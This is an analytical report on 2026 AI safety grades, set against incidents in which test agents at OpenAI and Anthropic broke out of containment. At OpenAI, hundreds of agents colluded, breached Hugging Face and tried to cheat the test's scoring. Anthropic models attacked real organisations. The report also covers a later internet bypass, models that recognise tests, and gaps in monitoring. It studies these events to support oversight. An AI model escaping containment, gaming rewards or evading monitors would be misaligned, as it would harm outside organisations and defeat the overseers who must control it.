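|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C | D | C- | Yes |
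| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | D- | F | F | None known |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- | F | D- | None known |
| xAI | D | F | D- | D | F | F | None known |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F | F | F | None known |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F | F | F | None known |

SaferAI grades only the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. They apply to what the company has committed to doing, so a framework can score well even if the company does not follow it.

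The two sets of grades are not independent. The Institute's own reviewers did the grading, but for the safety-frameworks domain they used SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence. Any agreement between the two organisations' rankings is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between raters who had worked separately.

The Institute acknowledged that it relied mainly on what companies chose to publish, could not check their claims, and might undervalue things that are hard to measure, such as safety culture. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators. Some indicators are only distantly related to safety in practice. One records whether a company completed the Institute's own survey, and another whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety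 Index* (2026) cautioned that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs.

### The year's incidents

The dates below come mostly from the companies' own reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems during a test. Anthropic does not notice until at least August |
| April | Earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic will disclose in July |
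| 26 May | An OpenAI agent in training reaches the internet without permission |
| 18 June | An OpenAI agent opens non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious agent activity, and staff let the test continue |
| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
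| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own models, and discloses this the next day |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations |
| 10 September | The Australian government learns about the Medicare files, 12 weeks after the event |

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It used agents, which are copies of a model that each work through a task alone, and meant to keep them apart from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimated that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and that about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test so that they could cheat on it.

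According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Training had also rewarded some earlier cheating, which may have taught the model mainly responsible for the incident to look for illicit solutions.

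The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem. In late May, one team noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet when they should not have. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team repaired the damaged system and let the tests resume. But the people who led that response did not know about the messages, or did not grasp what they meant. As at Boeing's Renton factory, someone close to the work had noticed a problem, but the full information did not reach the people who could act on it.

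OpenAI also had software that monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying the incident.

Anthropic's incidents were smaller. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company told its models that they had no internet access when they did. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which built the tests, knew about the error. In each incident, single copies of a model treated real organisations as part of the exercise. In the most serious, a model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic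 reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational mistake than a fault in the models. It changed its mind after more thorough experiments. In one, researchers reran the model behind the most worrying case with clearer signs that its targets were real, and the model mostly kept attacking. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed, and admitted that "our pre-release auditing did not warn us" of misbehaviour this severe.

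Axios reported that Meta had also said its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, and Google confirmed a similar incident. Much less is public about either case.

These events did limited damage, and the companies described no physical harm. Like leaks in a refinery, they showed that containment had failed. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". One of METR's investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, feared that it might be the last warning shot.

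### Did the grades separate the companies?

The four companies with confirmed test incidents have the four best overall grades, the opposite of what good grades would suggest. If four of the nine graded companies had been picked at random, the chance of picking exactly those four would have been 1 in 126. Safety frameworks show the same pattern. Four of the five graded companies that had published a framework had an incident, while none of the four without a framework is known to have had one.

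A company that runs few difficult tests has few opportunities for one to go wrong, so incidents at companies with good grades do not show that good grades make a company dangerous. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into an outside organisation, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that did only 1,000 such runs would have about a 4 percent chance of at least one breach. The calculation is rough, because the breaches came from a few faulty tests and were not independent.

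Anthropic also found its incidents only because it began a review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. By then its earliest known breach was about six months old. It later searched 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious as the first four. A company that had never searched its records would probably know of no incidents. The low-graded companies may have had no incidents, or they may have missed some or kept quiet about them, as some American builders appear to do with injuries.

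Capability also matters, because stronger models are better at getting past barriers and the companies that build them can usually afford larger safety teams, which help to earn better grades. Nine companies are far too few to separate the effects of capability, testing and honesty.

Comparing the four with one another supports the grades somewhat more. Anthropic had a higher overall grade than OpenAI, and its incidents involved no cooperation between agents and did less damage. But one pair of companies is weak evidence, and OpenAI led the risk-assessment domain. The Institute credited OpenAI with a broader set of tests and more varied outside testing, and the attack began during testing.

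### Which signs gave warning

The best overall grade the Institute's reviewers gave was a C+, and no company did better than a D+ for existential safety, the domain that includes monitoring of models inside the company. The reviewers advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using a model internally before putting it into wide internal use. In the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers had already pointed to a gap between companies' published frameworks and their practices.

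The poor marks for existential safety were therefore a fair warning about the whole industry. Like the ethics codes that most large firms have, though, they were little help in telling companies apart. Fortune (2025) had already reported Ds and Fs across that domain in December, so the warning was not new by July.

METR gave a more specific warning after assessing the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally from 16 February to 16 March. METR had access to the companies' best models and some private information. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that such agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents could not yet make one hard to shut down, but expected this to change substantially within months. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had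 much in common with this description, though they were taking a test, not doing the company's everyday work.

METR's assessment depended on the companies' voluntary cooperation. Any of them could have withdrawn partway through without the public knowing, and each could redact private information about itself. METR also acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. For METR's Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI similarly set the period that METR could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It had far less financial interest in OpenAI than Arthur Andersen had in Enron, but it could not compel answers.

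METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data.

### Pauses and a withheld model

The companies' response is the best evidence that some of their oversight worked. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs that its models might have reached the internet. It then paused outside cybersecurity testing of unreleased models, and for several weeks it paused the riskier parts of their training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the conditions for restarting. The company built software that blocks attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. It also told outside testers to check before every test that the model cannot reach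 the internet. Most training had resumed by 31 August, but Anthropic kept some of the riskier exercises on hold until staff could review them manually.

Some of Anthropic's checks had worked before the incidents. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of one model's training after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of them. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, so some faulty exercises stayed in use.

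OpenAI paused the main reinforcement-learning phase of training, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it planned to release. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it started on 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the changes had come at "great cost". It also reported outside experts' estimate that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million.

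OpenAI's restart rules dealt with specific failures. The company now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, staff had traced the suspicious activity to the agents but let the test continue.

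Despite the new safeguards, an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other work in which its most capable models use tools. Later that month Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

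GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a safeguard that worked before any harm. OpenAI held the model back because of its own tests, even though it had a release date and a commercial reason to keep it.

The pauses are weaker evidence. Each followed an incident, and the companies decided how long to stop and when the new safeguards were good enough. Outsiders know about the pauses mainly because the companies announced them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), for example, drew on Anthropic's post. There is no public sign that a regulator or other outside body had to approve a restart.

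### Which way of misleading fits

The incidents fit the wrong-hazard problem best. Risk-assessment grades measure how well a company looks for dangerous abilities in its models, mostly to decide how to release them safely. They do not cover whether the tests are secure, and the breaches at both OpenAI and Anthropic came from the tests. To see what a model could do, both companies ran it without the safeguards that protect the public version, so a badly contained test could be riskier than the finished product. AI companies can therefore earn credit for testing that creates the hazard, whereas BP's campaigns against falls did not themselves make an explosion more likely.

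The companies had also misjudged the hazard. OpenAI said it had focused its monitoring on internal use and on training its leading models, which it considered the riskiest work. Anthropic had launched a company-wide security effort in April and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. It later wrote that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outside firms.

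Some of what happened also fits the second problem, that outsiders can see that a safeguard exists but not what it covers. Someone who had read that OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning could not have known that the monitoring excluded these tests. The boards may be another example. OpenAI's summary of the attack and Anthropic's posts of July and August do not mention what the companies' directors knew, so there is no good public evidence on whether OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust made any difference.

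The case for the third problem, a rule that the people in charge can waive, is weaker. The Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous limits. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some work in the summer, and nobody has linked the weaker promises to the incidents. Running tests without the usual safeguards was a kind of exception, but it had a legitimate purpose. It resembled Enron's exceptions in its poor follow-up, since it was safe only if the test was sealed off and nobody checked that well enough.

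Even the wrong-hazard explanation fits AI companies less well than it fits Texas City. A C+ is a modest grade, and the reviewers' comments were often harsh, so a careful reader of the index would not have been reassured. There is also little evidence that people relied on these indicators. Lawmakers have written safety frameworks into reporting rules, but nobody has shown that an investor, customer or regulator made a decision because of a company's grade, as BP's executives reportedly did because of the injury rate.

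## Which measures at an AI company would track catastrophic risk?

The breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic began in badly contained tests, so their boards would have needed a measure of containment to see the risk in advance. The safety figures that AI companies most often publish measure how a model responds to requests.

### Figures for everyday harm

The best known of these figures is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests in a standard test that a model declines. Companies can also count user complaints. Some are certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Certification is evidence that an auditor found policies, assigned responsibilities and regular reviews. The standard does not set a level of safety that a model must reach, so certification is a governance indicator, like an ethics code.

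These figures are useful for routine risk. A rise in complaints about abusive answers, for example, is a good reason to fix a product. But no user could have complained about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because no user was talking to them.

Refusals are more closely linked to severe harm, since a model that declines to explain how to make a weapon removes one way to cause a disaster. But a high refusal rate is weak protection against someone who keeps trying. If a model refuses 98 percent of requests and each attempt is independent, the chance that it answers at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87 percent. With a refusal rate of 92 percent, the chance is above 99.9 percent.

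A refusal rate also ignores how often people make each kind of request. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, proposed multiplying the share of requests that a model answers by the share of real queries that contain such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 98 percent of requests about self-harm and 85 percent of requests for sexual content, but people made the second kind over 100 times as often. By this formula the model would answer about 900 requests for sexual content in every 100,000 queries, against about one about self-harm. (The paper's table gives different results for two of its four categories, which do not follow from the formula.)

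Even that correction is incomplete for catastrophic risk, because one answer that helps someone make a biological weapon could do more harm than all the others combined. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 79 percent relied mainly on pass or fail rates.

### Safetywashing

Some safety scores improve whenever a company builds a stronger model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 general benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and common sense, into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. It then checked how closely the models' rankings on various safety benchmarks matched their capability ranking. The paper defines "safetywashing" as presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety.

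| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts | 0.89 |
| MT-Bench | Replies that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Correct answers to hard science questions | 0.78 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting prompts written to get around a model's safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| WMDP, in three subjects | Lacking knowledge that would help with weapons or cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

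For comparison, Ren and colleagues put the correlation between math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college-entrance exams, at 0.82. MT-Bench was therefore almost as good a test of general ability as the general benchmarks.

The exceptions matter most for catastrophic risk. Stronger models were somewhat worse at resisting jailbreaks and knew much more that could help an attacker. A board that saw only MT-Bench scores could believe the company's models were becoming safer while their potential for severe harm grew. But a low correlation with capability does not make a test good, as Ren and colleagues pointed out, because the test can also be unrelated to safety.

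Later work supports part of the finding and complicates the rest. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, also found that more capable models generally scored as safer, but that capability alone did not make them reliably safe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for agents, including R-Judge, in which a model judges whether records of an agent's work are unsafe. The link between R-Judge results and capability depended on the scoring method. The correlation with a test of general knowledge was 0.71 when safe and unsafe records had equal weight, but only 0.16 when the score counted just the safe records that a model correctly recognised.

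A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have scored 0.69 out of 1 on R-Judge's headline measure, beating five of the 21 models with valid results without distinguishing safe cases from unsafe ones. Three of the benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models differently, so a company could look good or bad depending on which one it published. Wang and colleagues did not think this disagreement made any of the tests invalid, since each measures a different behaviour.

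The sample was small, and an apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks among seven models disappeared in a test of 18. Even so, a single published safety score seems a poor basis for comparing companies.

### A refusal score and a backlog of repairs

Suppose an AI company tests its model on 1,000 harmful requests and keeps a list of needed repairs to the barriers that keep agents inside a test. Over a year, the share of harmful requests the model refuses rises from 92 to 98 percent, while the number of overdue repairs rises from 5 to 20. The same pattern occurred at Texas City, where the injury rate fell while the share of process-safety actions completed also fell.

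| Figure | Change | What a board can learn from it | What it cannot learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal score | Harmful answers fall from 80 to 20 | The model handles these requests better | Whether an agent could escape from a test |
| Overdue containment fixes | Rise from 5 to 20 | More known gaps are open past their deadlines | How serious the gaps are, and how many remain unfound |

If each overdue fix carried an independent 1 percent chance of a serious breach in the next year, an increase from five overdue fixes to 20 would raise the chance of at least one breach from about 5 percent to about 18 percent. A better refusal score would not reduce that chance, so managers should not average the refusal score and the number of overdue fixes into a single safety score.

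The backlog could also have grown because staff searched more thoroughly. If they listed 50 fixes in the first year and 400 in the second, the overdue share would have dropped from 10 percent to 5 percent, even as the number overdue rose from 5 to 20. Directors therefore need to know how many problems staff found, how many they fixed, and how long the most serious ones have been open. If the serious ones are piling up, the board can suspend the riskiest tests until staff have repaired the barriers. The refusal score alone would give it no reason to do so.

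### Eight candidate measures

AI companies disclose some of the information below, mostly after an incident, but outsiders have no regular, comparable set of figures.

| Measure | Hazard it tracks | Can outsiders see it? | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue safety actions | Known gaps that stay open | Generally not | Move deadlines, or close fixes on paper |
| Share of agent activity monitored | Agents that misbehave unseen | In occasional statements | Add low-risk activity to raise the average |
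| Containment failures and near misses | Agents that get past a barrier | Only those that companies disclose | Search less, or define a failure narrowly |
| Time to detection and disclosure | Breaches that continue without a response | Partly, after a disclosure | Start the clock late |
| Exceptions to the safety framework | Commercial pressure that overrides the rules | Rarely | Rewrite the rule |
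| Launches delayed on safety grounds | Release of a model that did badly in tests | Partly, from announcements and leaks | Describe an ordinary delay as a safety delay |
| Protected staff surveys | Dangers that staff know about and managers do not | Generally not | Choose easy questions, or leave out contractors |
| Pay tied to safety | Managers who trade safety for speed | Sometimes, at listed companies | Pay for an easy figure, such as refusals |

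The number of overdue safety actions is the most useful of these measures for a board, because someone can act on it before anything goes wrong. An auditor can check the figure by sampling repairs that staff have marked as finished and testing whether the barriers hold.

A company's average monitoring coverage can hide gaps in its riskiest work. If high-risk tests make up 2 percent of its agent activity and it monitors everything else, its coverage is 98 percent even though it monitors none of those tests. OpenAI had left its monitoring software off during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. A company should report coverage of its riskiest work separately. It could also stage escapes by its agents and count how many its monitors miss, much as Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested counting alarms that fail in a test.

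A count of containment failures should be reported with the amount of activity that staff searched. Otherwise the company that searches most thoroughly will seem the most dangerous. The count should also include near misses, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes as frequent early warnings in safety-critical industries. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations using AI make near misses easy to report and protect the people who report them.

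Detection times are fairly hard to falsify afterwards because computer logs are timestamped. But average detection time covers only the incidents that somebody found, so it will be misleadingly short at a company that never discovers its slowest cases.

Enron's waivers of its ethics code were a better guide to its board's conduct than the code was, and a list of the exceptions an AI company makes to its safety framework could be as informative. The list should also include changes to the framework, such as weaker promises to pause, because a company that weakens a rule no longer needs to make an exception to it.

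Delaying a release for safety reasons costs a company money, so a delay is a more credible sign of commitment to safety than a policy document, particularly when the company had already set a release date, as OpenAI had for GPT-6.1 Astra. A company with no delays may have careful developers or low standards. Outsiders could more easily tell which if the company reported what its tests found before each launch.

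A survey can collect warnings that managers' reports leave out, as the Telos survey did at Texas City. An AI company would do best to have an outside firm ask the questions, keep individual answers from managers and include the contractors who build or run tests. The board should receive the results directly. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) notes that when each level of management has a reason to pass on good news, senior managers may receive only a small part of the information they need.

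Pay differs from the other measures because it affects how people treat them, as BP's bonuses did. An AI company could tie pay to overdue containment fixes, but only if someone with no stake in the bonus checks the fixes. Linking pay to a low number of reported near misses would be a mistake, since staff could earn it by not reporting them.

### Pairing a danger with a safeguard

Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, suggest how to connect such figures to decisions. A company first sets a risk tolerance, the level of risk it will not exceed. It then chooses key risk indicators, measurable signs of danger such as a model's skill at hacking, and key control indicators, which measure whether the safeguards work. Each danger threshold has a matching safeguard threshold. If a model crosses the first and the company cannot meet the second, the company has to stop development until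 it can.

One fictional example uses Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks. If a model solves 60 percent of the tasks, the company must reach a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent. The model's skill, the company's security and the accepted risk are linked, so any two determine the third. A company that accepts more risk can use weaker security at the same level of skill, and one with weak security has to stop at a lower level of skill to stay within the same risk limit.

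The FAA has a mature risk tolerance for aviation, limiting catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight. Campos and colleagues think regulators should also set the tolerance for AI, but no regulator had done so when they wrote, and they found no AI developer that had set one explicitly.

This pairing would have been more useful than the risk-assessment grades AI companies received before the incidents. Companies had tested how well their models could hack, which is a risk indicator, but had not measured as carefully whether the tests were sealed. Campos and colleagues had also warned that a model might escape control during training, so checking only the finished product would be too late. They proposed that outsiders verify containment measures and that companies keep a register naming the person responsible for each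 risk.

Nobody has shown that a score of 60 percent on a hacking benchmark corresponds to a particular chance of economic damage, and Campos and colleagues acknowledge that such links are still hard to establish. A precise risk tolerance could then become a formality, with experts producing whatever estimate a launch requires. Pairing capability scores with containment measures is still useful, because a company can agree to stop testing hacking agents when its containment drills fail, even if it cannot estimate the damage in dollars.

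### What companies must report

California's main frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and protects employees who report certain dangers. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

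Outsiders will see little of this directly because the incident reports and the companies' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use are exempt from California's public-records law, according to the Legislature's summary. The statute provides for anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. Its definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury and signs of a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so it may not cover a test agent that copies another company's files.

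The 15-day deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so it gives companies no reason to look for one. Anthropic's January breach could have gone unreported for months without any violation. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. They think the state still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

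In the European Union, the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can comply. Under the code, the deadline for a first report is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health.

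President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord has four layers: controls on models in training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both the team and the outside reviewer. The controls are supposed to prevent models from hacking other systems, so the accord addresses the hazard behind the summer's incidents, but it does not name a common auditor or a single testing method.

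Boeing's safety committee did not prevent the door-plug accident. The accord's fourth layer would be a good sign only if each company's committee received informative figures and acted on them. The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force, was due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

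The largest proposed changes since then are in California. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for mandatory safety standards, with independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations would also:

- cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours
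- let the state license auditors, and perhaps assign them to companies
- extend protection for whistleblowers to contractors and former employees
- allow officials to order the shutdown of a dangerous model

Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists these and other proposals. None is binding because they need legislation, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains. Legislators could not introduce new bills until they returned on 7 December. Newsom had already signed two laws in September, one creating a registry of AI auditors and the other a framework for organisations that verify safety.

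The proposal to have the state choose AI companies' auditors may matter more than the shutdown power, which has attracted more attention. Under the proposal, a company could no longer drop an auditor that asked awkward questions. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Enron's auditor was under much stronger pressure of the same kind.

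Anthropic and OpenAI both sent California proposals in October, which the Russian technology site iXBT described in *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). Anthropic suggested paying evaluators from a common state-managed fund and publishing risk reports at least every six months. OpenAI wanted yearly audits of whether companies follow their own rules, with separate technical assessments when serious risks arise. Both supported reporting more incidents, including cases where a model gets around its safeguards or exceeds its authority. That would cover many of the near misses that current law probably leaves out.

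### How far the refinery comparison holds

Refinery engineers know what can happen when a tower overfills, and their industry has decades of records on valves and pipes. AI companies have no comparable history. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that other industries derive their safety requirements from established regulations and standards, which frontier AI lacks.

The difference between AI companies and refineries is smaller for safeguards than for the disasters themselves. HSE's method starts with the ways an accident could happen and does not require a record of past accidents. The incidents of 2026 have already revealed some of those ways, such as a test with an open route to the internet. Even at refineries, it has not been proven that a site's overdue inspections predict its explosions. The gap is much wider for dangers that have not occurred, such as a model that helps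 someone start an epidemic, because experts have to judge which warning signs matter without past cases.

AI systems also change within months, so evidence about one model may not apply to the next. Suppose a company stages 1,000 escape attempts and its monitors catch every one. The company could then be 95 percent confident that its monitors miss fewer than about 0.3 percent of such attempts, by the calculation used earlier for years without a disaster. If 1,200 agents each made one attempt and the monitors missed 0.3 percent, there would be about a 97 percent chance that at least one got through. A stronger model might use methods the drills never included, and the company would have to start testing again.

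A company can compare its overdue fixes, its exceptions and the time it takes to detect breaches from one model to the next, because they depend on how people work. This is a good reason for a board to rely on them more than on test scores, which stay useful for less time. However, a company may have few overdue fixes only because it has not yet thought of the gaps that its next model will expose.

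Test awareness is harder to deal with. A relief valve opens at the same pressure whether or not an inspector is watching, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. A good result may therefore not carry over to ordinary use. A company can partly avoid the problem by testing its safeguards separately, for instance by instructing an agent to escape and checking whether the alarms work. This shows how well the alarms detect a known attack, but not whether a model would attack unprompted or whether it used its full ability in the test.

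Finally, indicators can't be checked against AI catastrophes because none has happened. Companies could check them against lesser events, such as whether companies with more overdue fixes go on to have more containment failures. One company would have too few failures to learn much, so several would need to pool their records and use the same definitions, as refiners do for serious leaks. Even then, the result would apply to containment failures, and researchers would still be guessing about catastrophes, a limit similar to that of the mining data.

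*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares current AI development with the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX crashes. It argues that organisations can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, however capable their AI systems are. Its cases, like BP, Boeing and Enron, were chosen because they ended badly, so they give a reason to look for drift at AI companies but no estimate of how often drift leads to disaster.

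Aviation may be a better model than refining for collecting the evidence. *Beyond Training* (2026) stresses the separation between airlines, their regulators and crash investigators, and argues that without it operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. It also cites a proposal to separate incident reporting from legal liability under the EU's AI Act.

California is likely to face this problem soon. In the week of the governor's announcement, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by the company's agents. People harmed by an attack need a way to hold a company responsible, but a company that expects its reports to become evidence against it has a reason to search its records less thoroughly. Under the November proposals, the Office of Emergency Services, which already receives the companies' incident reports, would also investigate after every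 emergency shutdown.
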